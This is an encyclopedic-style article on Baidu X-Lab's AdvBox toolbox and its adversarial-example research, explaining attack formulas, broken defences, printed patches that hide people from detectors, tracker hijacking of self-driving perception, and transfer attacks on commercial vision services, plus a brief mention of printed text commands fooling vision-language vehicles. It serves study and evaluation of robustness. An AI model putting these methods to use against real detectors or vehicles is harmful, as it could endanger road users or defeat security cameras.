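# Baidu X-Lab's AdvBox toolkit and its research on adversarial robustness

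## Baidu X-Lab and the AdvBox toolbox, 2018 to 2020

AdvBox is an open-source Python toolbox for making adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get them wrong, usually while a person still sees the original content. Its developers worked at X-Lab, a research group in the security division of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Between 2018 and 2020, the group released AdvBox, made printed T-shirts that hide the wearer from a person detector, attacked commercial image-recognition services, and built Perceptron, a benchmark of how much disturbance a vision model can tolerate before it fails.

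Tao Wei (Wei Tao in Chinese order) headed X-Lab. *Dr. Wei (Lenx) Tao*, his entry in the security-conference database InfoconDB, lists him as Baidu's chief security scientist and an adjunct professor at Peking University. He also directed systems-security projects at Baidu, including MesaLock Linux (a memory-safe Linux distribution), the Rust SGX SDK (for programs that run in Intel's protected memory enclaves) and OpenRASP (which protects web applications while they run).

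Most of the people behind AdvBox worked in Beijing. Liu Yan, who publishes as Dou Goodman, led X-Lab's AI security team and started the project, according to the speaker biographies for Liu's 2019 talk at the hacker conference DEF CON China, *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*. Wang Yang maintained the code, and Hao Xin worked on object detection and image classification. Jay Xiong was also part of the Beijing group. X-Lab also had staff at Baidu USA, where Zhenyu Zhong and Yunhan Jia researched adversarial robustness.

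### Adversarial examples

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make a strong deep neural network mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Different networks trained on different data often mislabeled the same altered image.

The change made to an image is called the perturbation. *Advbox*, the toolbox's white paper (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020), measures its size with the standard family of norms, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where δᵢ is the change to pixel i. The L0 norm counts the pixels changed, L2 is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel.

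The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the size of the perturbation. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights and can compute its gradients, the rates at which its output changes with each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the technical description of IBM's rival library ART, gives the usual ways to attack without direct access to the gradients. The attacker can make adversarial examples on a substitute model and rely on transferability, the tendency of an example made for one model to fool another. The attacker can also estimate the gradients by querying the target with many slightly different inputs.

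The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let L be the loss, the quantity that training drives down and that is high when the model's answer is wrong. The attacker computes the gradient of L with respect to the pixels, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

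x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

This takes one gradient computation, and no pixel moves by more than ε, so the L-infinity norm of the perturbation is at most ε.

A linear model shows why such a small change can be enough. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of size 0.01 (some positive, some negative), adds the results, and labels the image "cat" when the total is above zero. An image scores 0.2. The attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03, about 8 grey levels out of 255, and raises every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, so all 1,000 lower it by 0.3, to −0.1, and the label changes. Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect because the changes to the score would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical shift of 0.0003 × √1,000, just under 0.01.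 In general, changing each of n pixels by ε in this way moves the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average weight size, so the more pixels an image has, the less each one needs to change.

The perturbation in the example has an L-infinity norm of 0.03, an L2 norm of about 0.95 and an L0 norm of 1,000. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 on all three. The two changes are nearly the same size in L2 but very different in L-infinity and L0, so a robustness figure means little without the norm used to measure it.

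Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25. A simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, and a stronger maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Their broader claim, that deep networks fail because they too behave almost linearly, has less support. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The attack still works on deep networks, but the arithmetic above is exact only for linear models.

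### How AdvBox works

Sources disagree about when AdvBox first came out, but August 2018 is the safer date for its public release. Ecosyste.ms' *Advbox Family*, an index entry drawn from GitHub's records, dates the repository to 8 August 2018. The oldest files in Baidu's *AdvBox* (2018), the repository page as it stood that December, have the same date. The white paper's reference list dates the tool to March 2018. That may refer to use inside Baidu, or to earlier code, since the later documentation links to an adversarial-example directory in the model collection of PaddlePaddle, Baidu's deep learning framework. By December 2018 the toolbox had reached version 0.4, and Baidu described it as already widely used within the company. Baidu's *AdvBox* package on PyPI, the Python package index, is version 0.4.1 and runs only on Python 2.

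The code has three main classes. The model class wraps a network and supplies its predictions and, where available, its gradients. The attack class contains the search algorithms and the distance measure. The adversary class holds the original image, the altered image and the target label if there is one, and checks whether the attack has caused a misclassification. Attacks interact only with the wrapper, so the same FGSM code can run on networks from PaddlePaddle, PyTorch, Caffe2, MxNet, Keras or TensorFlow. In Baidu's Keras example, the user loads a pretrained ResNet-50 image classifier, gives the wrapper the network's input, its logits (the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities), the permitted pixel range and the preprocessing values, and then runs the attack in a few lines of code.

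AdvBox supports models behind an interface through GraphPipe, Oracle software that serves a trained model at a network address. The user runs two commands and writes no code. The first command starts the model as a service in a Docker container, and the second runs advbox_tools.py with the service's address. GraphPipe also lets AdvBox support CNTK and scikit-learn models saved in ONNX, a model exchange format.

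The script uses an attack called local search. It makes extreme changes to individual pixels, measures how far the correct class's score falls, perturbs the pixels that matter most, and searches nearby for the next ones. By default it changes five pixels a round for at most 200 rounds. In Baidu's sample run against SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, the attack changed the label of a picture of a mug from coffee mug (class 504 in the standard ImageNet numbering) to bucket (class 463) on the fourth try, after about 100 seconds.

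That run demonstrates the attack but is weak evidence of anything more. The leading labels in the log have scores of about 0.0015 and 0.0013, when an even spread across ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give each one 0.001. Either the network's scores were almost flat by then or the script rescaled them before printing, so the log does not show how confident the network was in its original answer. Local search also needs those scores, so it would not work against a service that returns only a label.

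### The attacks

The white paper lists six attacks, all of which need gradients in their standard form:

- FGSM takes the single step described above.
- BIM, the basic iterative method, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and after each one pulls the image back to within ε of the original.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, is nearly the same procedure, usually with a random starting point inside the permitted range.
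- DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the current image, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes.
- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, works out which pixels would do most to raise the score of a chosen wrong class, changes those, and repeats, which keeps the L0 norm low.
- C&W, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, minimises ‖x' − x‖² + c·ℓ(x'), where ℓ reaches zero only once the model gives the label the attacker wants, and uses binary search to find the smallest c that works.

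Baidu's README of December 2018 has a different list, with ten attacks and no PGD. It includes L-BFGS, the optimisation method Szegedy and colleagues used; ILCM, a form of BIM that targets the class the model rates least likely; and MI-FGSM, which carries momentum from one step to the next. It also includes two black-box attacks, local search and single pixel attack, which sets one pixel to black or white and tries every pixel in turn.

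The difference matters because Goodman and colleagues present black-box attacks on commercial services as setting AdvBox apart from earlier tools, but none of their six algorithms is a black-box method. Within the toolbox, only the GraphPipe script and the two simple pixel attacks from the older list support that claim. The group attacked cloud services in separate research.

### The defences

AdvBox also implements six defences, but the list was already outdated when the white paper appeared in January 2020. A defence may stop an attacker who is unaware of it but fail against an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack with that defence in mind.

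Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels in an image, which rounds away small changes. Spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes isolated large changes. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran adaptive attacks on both methods. At the settings their inventors recommended for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, they found an adversarial example for every image they tried. Squeezing raised the average L2 distortion the attack needed from 0.214 to 0.945, but He and colleagues still judged the changes imperceptible. With smoothing, the attack needed an average of 0.205, slightly less than with no defence.

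Gaussian augmentation adds random noise to the training images. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) reimplemented the version that the white paper cites and broke it every time with their existing attack, without modifying it. The noise raised the distortion they needed on CIFAR-10 only from 0.56 to 0.66. This result was foreseeable, because in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues had trained networks on random noise as a control, and those networks still misclassified at least 86.2% of FGSM examples.

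Label smoothing changes the target outputs a network trains on. For ten digits, the target might be 0.91 for the right digit and 0.01 for each of the others, instead of 1 and 0. (The white paper credits this to Xu and colleagues, the inventors of feature squeezing; *PixelDefend* (2017) credits Warde-Farley and Goodfellow.) Researchers still disagreed about how well it worked when the white paper came out. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) had reported that such methods, combined with Gaussian noise, often gave more robustness than adversarial training. Later in 2020, *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* concluded that label smoothing brings no real or stable robustness, and that larger attack steps, restarts and different starting points were the key to breaking it.

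Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of binary digits, one per threshold, with a 1 for each threshold the value passes. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the encoding changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity limit of 0.031, its inventors reported 50% accuracy under attack, and 80% when they combined the encoding with adversarial training.

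Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the encoding had only made the gradients hard to compute. They used the real encoding to compute the model's output, but replaced the staircase with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Under the same limit, accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and to 30% for the encoding with adversarial training.

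The remaining defence is adversarial training, which puts adversarial examples into the training data with their correct labels. Athalye and colleagues did not invalidate its inventors' claims, but they measured only 47% accuracy for it under the same limit. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy. VentureBeat's report on the AdvBox white paper quoted Jamal Atif, a professor at Université Paris-Dauphine, who put the best achievable accuracy at 45% and called that the state of the art.

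Athalye and colleagues published their attack on thermometer encoding in February 2018. Baidu's README of December 2018 lists five defences, not including thermometer encoding, which appears in later documentation and in the white paper. X-Lab therefore seems to have added the method after its failure was public, and neither document includes a warning. A toolbox can legitimately include a broken defence as a target for testing attacks. But a developer who read the list as advice on protecting a product would have had no way to tell that adaptive attacks had already broken four of the six methods.

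### The AdvBox Family

The developers renamed the core toolbox AdversarialBox and grouped several smaller projects around it. Baidu's *Advbox Family* page lists AdvSDK, a lightweight kit for making adversarial examples in PaddlePaddle; AdvDetect, for finding adversarial examples in large volumes of data; and AdvPoison, on the corruption of training data. The page also lists worked applications, including the T-shirt. The face-recognition attack targets FaceNet, a model that turns each face into a list of numbers and compares faces by the distance between the lists. X-Lab used that distance in the loss of a gradient-based attack. The white paper shows one result, with a photograph of Bill Gates, one of Michael Jordan, and an altered picture that FaceNet wrongly labels as Jordan. It gives no success rate over a set of faces, and the figure's caption is the one for the T-shirt. The deepfake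 detector is different because its published script sends a picture or video to Baidu's cloud service, which does the detection.

### What was new in AdvBox

AdvBox largely inherited its attack code from Foolbox, a Python package from the University of Tübingen, and Baidu's documentation page, *Adversarialbox*, credits version 1 of that package. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) had already divided the work among models, attacks, distances, success criteria and an "adversarial" object that stores the result, and AdvBox's three classes follow that plan closely. Foolbox also includes both of AdvBox's black-box attacks and the idea that an attack should tune its own settings to find the smallest perturbation that works. It had more than 15 attacks, while AdvBox had ten. IBM's ART includes all six of AdvBox's defence methods.

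X-Lab mostly made adversarial testing accessible to more users. AdvBox supported PaddlePaddle, Baidu's own framework, which neither Rauber and colleagues nor Nicolae and colleagues list among the frameworks their better-known libraries support. The GraphPipe script let users run a first black-box test with two commands. X-Lab also applied the algorithms to things a security team might worry about, such as a camera at a door.

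In the white paper, Goodman and colleagues argue for AdvBox with a table comparing it to Foolbox, ART, CleverHans (an earlier attack library) and DEEPSEC (a platform for evaluating attacks and defences). They chose the table's rows themselves, and two of them, attacks on machine learning as a service and "actual attack scenario", are features they promote. A tick in the table shows only that a feature exists, not that an attack finds small perturbations or that a defence holds. The abstract describes AdvBox as able to benchmark the robustness of models, but the paper reports no benchmark scores. It doesn't give any network's accuracy under attack or check AdvBox's attacks against another library's. Rauber and colleagues had asked Foolbox users to report the version, inputs, attacks, settings, success criterion and distance measure with every result, but the white paper contains no results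 and so no such details to compare.

Within months, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) at Tsinghua University discussed AdvBox in the appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, a paper for the computer vision conference CVPR. They explained why they had built their own platform when CleverHans, Foolbox, ART and AdvBox already existed. Each of the four had fewer than 10 of the 15 attacks they wanted, and most of those it had were white-box attacks. The platforms included few defences and lacked the original pretrained models for them, so a test might measure a flawed copy. None of the platforms could produce the curves they wanted of accuracy against perturbation size and attack strength.

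These complaints about coverage apply to all four platforms. Dong and colleagues reported no errors in AdvBox, but they repeated an earlier charge that DEEPSEC contained incorrect implementations and tested defences with examples made against undefended models. Their appendix describes twelve attack methods, of which AdvBox's documentation lists five: FGSM, BIM, the momentum method, DeepFool and C&W. Six of the seven missing methods are black-box attacks that query the target.

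## Printed patterns that fool object detectors, 2018 to 2019

The attacks in AdvBox change the pixels of an image file. Someone beside a road or in front of a security camera can change the scene but not the file. In 2018 and 2019, X-Lab therefore worked on adversarial patches. These are printed or pasted patterns that cover one area of a scene and make an object detector miss objects or detect objects that are not there.

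### How YOLOv3 finds objects

An object detector finds the objects in an image and gives each one a box, a class and a confidence score. X-Lab's main target was YOLOv3 ("You Only Look Once"), a fast detector by Joseph Redmon and Ali Farhadi. *Perception Deception*, the slides for a 2018 conference talk by Zhong, Jia and colleagues, describes a version with 147 layers and 62 million parameters. That version was trained on MS COCO, a set of everyday photographs with 80 classes of object, including people, cars and stop signs.

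YOLOv3 divides a 416×416-pixel image using three grids, of 13×13, 26×26 and 52×52 cells. It predicts three boxes for each cell, so it always produces 3 × (13² + 26² + 52²) = 10,647 candidate boxes, however many objects are in the image.

Each candidate consists of 85 numbers. Four of them, tx, ty, tw and th, set the box's position and size. The horizontal centre is σ(tx) + cx, where cx is the cell's column and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, which keeps the centre inside the cell. The width is pw·e^(tw), where pw is the width of a preset template box. The vertical position and height work the same way. The fifth number is an objectness score, the estimated likelihood that the box contains any object, and the other 80 are class scores. The software then drops the low-scoring candidates and, where several boxes overlap on one object, keeps only the highest-scoring one.

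An attacker can exploit that last step in two ways, which Zhong and colleagues called fabrication and vanishing. The attacker can fabricate an object by pushing a single empty candidate over the threshold. Making an object vanish is usually harder because several candidates cover it. If the attack suppresses only the best one, the next best takes its place. Zhong and colleagues split fabrication into a naive form, which produces more detections of a chosen class anywhere in the image, and a precise form, which puts the false object in a chosen spot. Their vanishing attack tried to remove a whole class from the image.

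### The Black Hat Europe talk

Zhong, Jia and Tao Wei gave the talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe on 6 December 2018, with Weilin Xu, a doctoral student at the University of Virginia and a co-inventor of feature squeezing. They began with digital attacks on YOLOv3, using FGSM, JSMA and C&W to illustrate the L-infinity, L0 and L2 norms. All three attacks can change pixels anywhere in the frame, including the sky and trees, which nobody can do on a real road. Tampering with the camera's video feed would get around this, but in the talk's abstract, Zhong and Jia (2018) considered altering the object itself more practical.

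The researchers assumed a white-box attack in which the attacker controls one flat patch, such as a company logo. During the attack, software resizes the patch, tilts it into perspective and pastes it into a photograph. These operations are differentiable, so the attacker can compute how each pixel of the patch affects the detector's scores and adjust the patch step by step.

Restricting the changes to a patch dealt with the first obstacle, the limited area an attacker controls. Four others remained.

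Printers and cameras distort colour. The group printed a chart of 32×21 colours on an office printer, photographed it with an iPhone X and got visibly different colours back. Their remedy was the non-printability score, which Mahmood Sharif and colleagues had used in 2016 to attack face recognition. If P is the set of colours the printer can reproduce, the score of a colour c is the product of its distances to all of them:

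NPS(c) = ∏ |c − p|, over every p in P

A printable colour scores zero because its distance to itself is zero. Including the sum of all pixel scores in the loss steers the patch towards colours that a printer can reproduce.

A person putting up a patch will also not place it in exactly the position used in the software. The group applied a random perspective transformation at each step of the optimisation so that the patch could not depend on exact placement.

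To handle changes in distance and angle, they combined those random transformations with a penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The penalty favours broad areas of colour over fine detail, which a camera loses from far away. The slides present this combination as an alternative to expectation over transformation (EOT), the standard way to optimise a patch for its average effect over many simulated views. The difference looks small, since EOT also usually estimates that average by drawing a random transformation at each step.

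They had no remedy for changing light. The slides list glare and dimness among the obstacles, and the corresponding advice is to "get a stable environment".

The talk ended with a demonstration, and the group concluded only that a white-box physical attack on an object detector is achievable with careful setup. In a disclaimer, the group said that it had not targeted any commercial driving system, was not commenting on weaknesses in existing ones, and offered its results as a proof of concept. The slides give no success rate. The setting of the tests is also unclear, because a later paper by the same group describes them as indoor experiments in one passage and "real-world car testing" in another.

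Other researchers had already published success rates for this kind of attack. In August 2018, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, reported hiding stop signs from YOLOv2, the previous version. The detector missed the altered signs in over 85% of video frames in a laboratory. Outdoors, it missed them in 72.5% of frames with a full poster and 63.5% with stickers. The paper also gave preliminary results for stickers that make the detector detect nonexistent objects. X-Lab's talk is more useful as an account of the engineering than as evidence of how often the attack works.

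### Hiding people from a camera

X-Lab's most thoroughly measured attempt to hide people from detectors was a 2018 collaboration with students in Seattle and Beijing, *Building Towards "Invisible Cloak"*, by Yang, Xiong and colleagues. Zhong was the corresponding author, and Jay Xiong was then at the University of Washington. The paper attacked Tiny YOLO, a small detector with a 7×7 grid, two boxes per cell and 20 classes. The attack minimized the highest "person" score among all the boxes, so it always targeted whichever box currently scored highest.

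Patterns made separately for each of 50 photographs cut the detector's rate of finding people from 100% to zero. Making one sticker that works on many photographs is harder. The group optimised some of its stickers over 63 simulated rotations of up to three degrees, then digitally pasted each sticker onto 50 photographs. The best sticker optimised over rotations cut detection from 100% to zero when placed on the person. Its counterpart made without rotations cut detection only to 80%, and a plain white rectangle had no effect. On 318 more varied photographs from ImageNet, the best sticker lowered detection to 55%, compared with 97% for the white rectangle.

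In the physical test, a person held a laptop displaying the sticker, and the detection rate fell to 28%. Yang and colleagues report this as a 72% success rate but don't say how many photographs they used. A screen also avoids the colour loss of printing, and they wrote that their method still needed improvement for printed stickers. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the pattern would work on cloth.

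X-Lab showed its "stealth T-shirt" at DEF CON China in 2019. In the pictures that Goodman and colleagues published, a black sheet of paper stands in for part of the shirt. Two men, one in grey and one in red, face a camera whose software draws a green box around each person it detects. Whichever man the sheet covers, only the other has a box. Swapping the sheet rules out the possibility that the detector missed one of the men regardless of the sheet, but a blank sheet might also have hidden enough of the body to lower the detection score. Yang and colleagues had run that control, but Goodman and colleagues do not mention one.

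Goodman and colleagues also claimed that their pattern was smaller than a patch Simen Thys and colleagues had used earlier in 2019 to hide people from a detector, and that it held up better when the fabric folded, turned or stretched. They supported this with pictures but gave no measured rates for either pattern, so the claim is untested.

In *Hack Object Detector is just Like Training Neural Networks*, a talk at the 2019 HITB GSEC security conference, Xiong, Wang and colleagues explained how the group tried to make such stickers more reliable. The code went into AdvBox. Training adjusts the weights on fixed data until the predictions match the labels, while the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input until the predictions move away from the labels. Both follow gradients, so training techniques might also work for the attack. One is to optimise the sticker over a large batch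 of images, which makes it less dependent on a particular photograph. Another is to choose good starting values.

The second idea became "adversarial initialization", in which the group chose the sticker's starting pixel values to get a larger perturbation at every step. As in the earlier linear example, a larger perturbation in the right direction moves the score further and leaves more margin for losses caused by the camera and surroundings. The group optimised the sticker on more than 1,200 images of people against a small YOLOv2 model.

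The drawbacks were a worse final loss value and a sticker with more saturated colours. The group compared the old and new stickers by showing or covering each one in front of a camera and watching the detector's confidence, but the slides again contain no rates. The group says the method works by making the perturbation larger, so a fair test would also need an ordinary sticker with equally strong colours.

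### Tracker hijacking

All of these tests covered only the detector. A self-driving car also runs multiple object tracking, which links the detections in successive video frames into trajectories, and uses those trajectories to plan its route. In May 2019, members of X-Lab and academic colleagues argued in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) that this extra step defeats most attacks on detectors, including their own. The machine-learning conference ICLR published the final version in 2020 (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2020).

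The tracker they studied keeps a Kalman filter for each object, which stores an estimate of the object's position and velocity. In every frame the filter first predicts the new position from the old position and velocity. It then corrects the prediction using the new detection:

estimate = prediction + K × (detection − prediction)

The gain K is larger when the designer expects less noise in the detections. The software also uses the difference between detection and prediction to correct the velocity. It matches detections to tracks by comparing each predicted box with each detected box and pairing those that overlap most. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

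Two thresholds protect the tracker from occasional errors. It starts a new track only after detecting an object for H frames, and it deletes a track only after R frames without a match. The recommended values for video at 30 frames per second are H = 6 and R = 60, or 0.2 seconds and 2 seconds. A patch that only hides a car from the detector must therefore work for 60 frames in a row before the tracker drops the car.

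Tracker hijacking exploits the tracker's velocity estimate. The patch erases the real bounding box and creates a similar one slightly to the side, close enough for the software to match it to the existing track. The filter then treats the shift as movement.

Suppose a car's box is 100 pixels wide, centred at 200 and not moving across the image, and the tracker requires an IoU of at least 0.3. In the first attacked frame, the patch moves the detected box to 240. The two boxes share 60 pixels out of 140, an IoU of 0.43, so the tracker adds the false box to the car's track. If the filter adds half of the 40-pixel difference to both position and velocity, it estimates that the car is at 220 and moving at 20 pixels a frame, and predicts 240 for the next frame. If the patch stops working here, the real box at 200 still matches and the attack fails. If the patch hides the car for one more frame,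 the predicted position moves to 260. Its IoU with the real car is then 40/160, or 0.25, so the tracker no longer matches the car to its track.

The detector works normally again, but the false track can last up to two seconds, while the real car has no track for 0.2 seconds. Jia and colleagues describe two uses. A patch on a parked car could make it seem to pull out into the road, causing an emergency stop. A patch on the car in front could make it seem to leave the lane, so the car behind might run into it.

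They tested the attack on recorded video, with YOLOv3 as the detector. They selected 20 clips by hand from 100 random ones in the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset, ten for each scenario, and marked a small patch area on the back of a vehicle in each. On average the attack needed two to three consecutive frames. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time with three frames, and 50% or 30% of the time with one, depending on the filter's noise setting. For comparison, they reproduced the vanishing attack from the Black Hat talk, which succeeded at most about 25% of the time unless it fooled the detector for the full R frames. Those successes were partly luck, because they happened when the vehicle changed direction while the object was missing.

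According to the paper, a vanishing attack must succeed in 98.3% of frames, or 59 in 60, but this understates the difficulty. If frames were independent, a patch that worked 98% of the time would have only about a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) of fooling 60 in a row. A 90% chance would require a per-frame rate of 99.8%. The best road test that Jia and colleagues cite had a rate of 72%, which would give about three chances in a billion of fooling 60 frames in a row, but a 37% chance of fooling three. Neighbouring frames look alike, so successes come in runs and the true odds are better than these, but fooling 60 frames in a row would still be far less likely than fooling three.

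However, the near-100% figure applies only when the patch has already fooled the detector in the required way in all three frames. The patch must put a false box of the right size in the right place, which is harder than making a box disappear. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) retested the whole attack with the tracker from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform. The attack succeeded 24.8% of the time on three detectors and 8.3% on a fourth, YOLOX. The original method adds the goals of erasing the car's box and creating a false one into a single loss. With a low weight on creating, the car's box just disappeared, and with a high weight, either nothing changed or several boxes appeared.

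Ma and colleagues were promoting a replacement, which pursues one goal at a time and reached 98.1% in their digital tests. But Qi Alfred Chen co-wrote both papers, so the retest was hardly hostile. The 2019 work gives good evidence that the tracker is vulnerable once the detector has failed in a particular way, but much weaker evidence that its patch can cause that failure.

### Tests on real vehicles

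Ma and colleagues also tested their new patch outdoors by fixing a printed square, 29 inches on each side, to the back of a sedan and filming it with a camera set up like Apollo's. When they ran the recordings through Apollo's detector and tracker, the hijack worked in 77.5% of cases overall, 85% on a sunny rooftop and 70% in the dimmer parking structure below. These averages cover eight conditions with five clips each. The attack needed full knowledge of the detector, and no car was driving itself. The group tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where the attack led to collisions or unnecessary stops in 81.3% of runs on average.

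In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 security conference NDSS, Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked reliably against certain functions, but that success did not generalise, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. None of the attacks came from X-Lab, so the study does not measure its patches directly.

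One reason for the failures was what Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. Once a car has recognised a sign at some location, it keeps it on record even if later frames miss the sign. This protects against vanishing attacks, much as the 60-frame threshold does in a tracker. It does not protect against false signs, because a brief mistake is enough to register one. The study found that hiding a sign was harder than making one appear.

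Some attacks work on production cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial system in real driving, without access to its model. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or street art but that recognition systems classify as road signs. They drove two production cars past the patterns ten times per scenario, clearing the sign memory between runs. A false 5 km/h limit or children-crossing warning appeared on the display in 97% of runs. They did not measure whether the cars braked.

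Research in 2026 has focused more on how the vehicle behaves. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused over 70% misdetection had no effect on a complete driving system, and argues for tests on hardware with the control loop running. *Beyond Crash* (2026) measured steering on a physical test platform, with patches displayed on a phone screen. In one setting, the average steering angle was 1.4 degrees without an attack, −20.5 with the "left" patch and 13.1 with the "right" patch.

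Fooling newer systems that combine vision and language may not require an optimised pattern of pixels. The Decoder reported on CHAI, an attack that uses printed commands such as "Turn left". It worked in the researchers' tests in simulation and on a small robotic vehicle.

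## Attacks on commercial image-recognition services, 2019 to 2020

X-Lab needed the detector's weights to make its patches, but companies that sell image recognition over the internet keep their models' weights private. A customer uploads a picture and receives labels, usually with confidence scores, and an attacker can't compute gradients from those. X-Lab repeatedly said this creates a false sense of security, and in 2019 and 2020 it tried to prove this by attacking services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the image-recognition company Clarifai.

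The belief had some basis, because attacks that estimate gradients from queries alone can be expensive to run against a commercial service. In January 2020, Liu, writing as Dou Goodman, cited one that succeeded 95.5% of the time but needed 104,342 queries on average.

An attacker can avoid most of the queries by making the adversarial example on a substitute model and relying on it to transfer to the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, had already used substitutes against models hosted by Amazon and Google, but they knew the training data. On Amazon's platform, for example, they uploaded the MNIST digits and trained a classifier with the default settings before querying it for labels. X-Lab attacked finished products, which the companies had trained on their own data.

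### Shared feature extractors

Many developers build vision models by transfer learning. They take a public network already trained on ImageNet, keep its early layers as a feature extractor, and train new layers on top for their own task. The extractor turns pixels into measurements of edges, textures and shapes, which the new layers use to name or locate objects. If many services use the same few public extractors, an image that disrupts one extractor may also disrupt every service built on it.

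X-Lab made this argument at the security conference Black Hat Asia on 28 March 2019. According to the talk's abstract, Black Hat's *The Cost of Learning from the Best* (2019), the group found that most mainstream object detectors reuse the first layers of models that won the ImageNet contest.

In the slides, Wei, Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that starts by guessing which extractor the service uses. For each popular candidate, such as VGG-16, ResNet-50 or MobileNet, the attacker makes images that disrupt that network's last few layers, sends them to the service and records how far the confidence score falls. In their illustration, the score for "cat" drops from 0.89 to 0.41. The attacker then makes the final adversarial examples using the extractor that seems to match.

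Against an object-detection service, disrupting the extractor's features worked 33% of the time with two queries and 86% with 100. Attacking the object's score directly worked 16% of the time with two queries and 65% with 100. The slides don't give the number of images or the size of the perturbations. According to the slides, the attack on features needs a larger perturbation, which may explain part of its higher success rate. A falling score also doesn't prove that the service uses a particular extractor, since any strong enough disturbance could lower it, and the slides show no control with random noise of the same size.

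The talk also covered Google's filter for explicit images. Simple geometric changes got many such images past the filter, but Google's object-detection service withstood the same kind of change.

### Dispersion reduction

The attack on features became a method called dispersion reduction, which X-Lab presented in May 2019 in a short paper, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019). The longer version, *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2019), appeared at CVPR in 2020 and lists no Baidu affiliation.

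Most attacks increase a loss that depends on the task, so an example made to fool a classifier may not fool a detector or a text reader. Dispersion reduction instead targets a feature map, the grid of numbers produced by a middle layer of a public network. It changes the image step by step to lower the standard deviation of those numbers, which reduces the contrast in the network's features while the image looks much the same. The attacker needs no label and sends no queries to the target.

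Suppose a layer produces the features 3, 1, 1 and 3, and the next layer computes a "cat" score with the weights 1, −1, −1 and 1. The score is 3 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 4. If the attack flattens the features to 2, 2, 2 and 2, their average stays the same but the score falls to zero. More generally, for features a and weights w, a small step of the attack changes the score in proportion to

−Cov(w, a) / Std(a)

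The score therefore falls whenever large weights tend to coincide with large features, and that overlap is usually why the network recognised the object. This argument assumes a single linear layer after the features. It also shows only that the correct class's score falls, and a classifier changes its label only if another class then scores higher. A detector is easier to fool in this respect because it drops any object whose score falls below the threshold.

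Lu and colleagues tested dispersion reduction with each pixel changing by at most 16 grey levels out of 255. They made adversarial examples on three public classifiers and tried them on five object detectors with two datasets, 30 combinations in all. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a standard detection score with a maximum of 100. The detectors' mAP averaged 12.8 under dispersion reduction and 16.7 under the best rival attack. On semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, the corresponding scores were 20.0 and 25.9.

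The new attack did better in 25 of the 30 detection comparisons, and all five exceptions were on YOLOv3, the detector that X-Lab had attacked with its patches. The paper's introduction overstates the advantage, giving mAP as 52% lower and segmentation scores as 31% lower than with the best rival, but the averages above work out at 23% lower for both.

The commercial tests used four Google Cloud Vision services, with 100 images from each dataset. With adversarial examples made on VGG-16, Google's top label matched its original result for only 23% of images, and text detection recognised 4.1% of words. With the best rival attack on the same network, these figures were 39% and 15.9%. The mAP for object detection fell to 32.9, and the explicit-content filter also became less accurate.

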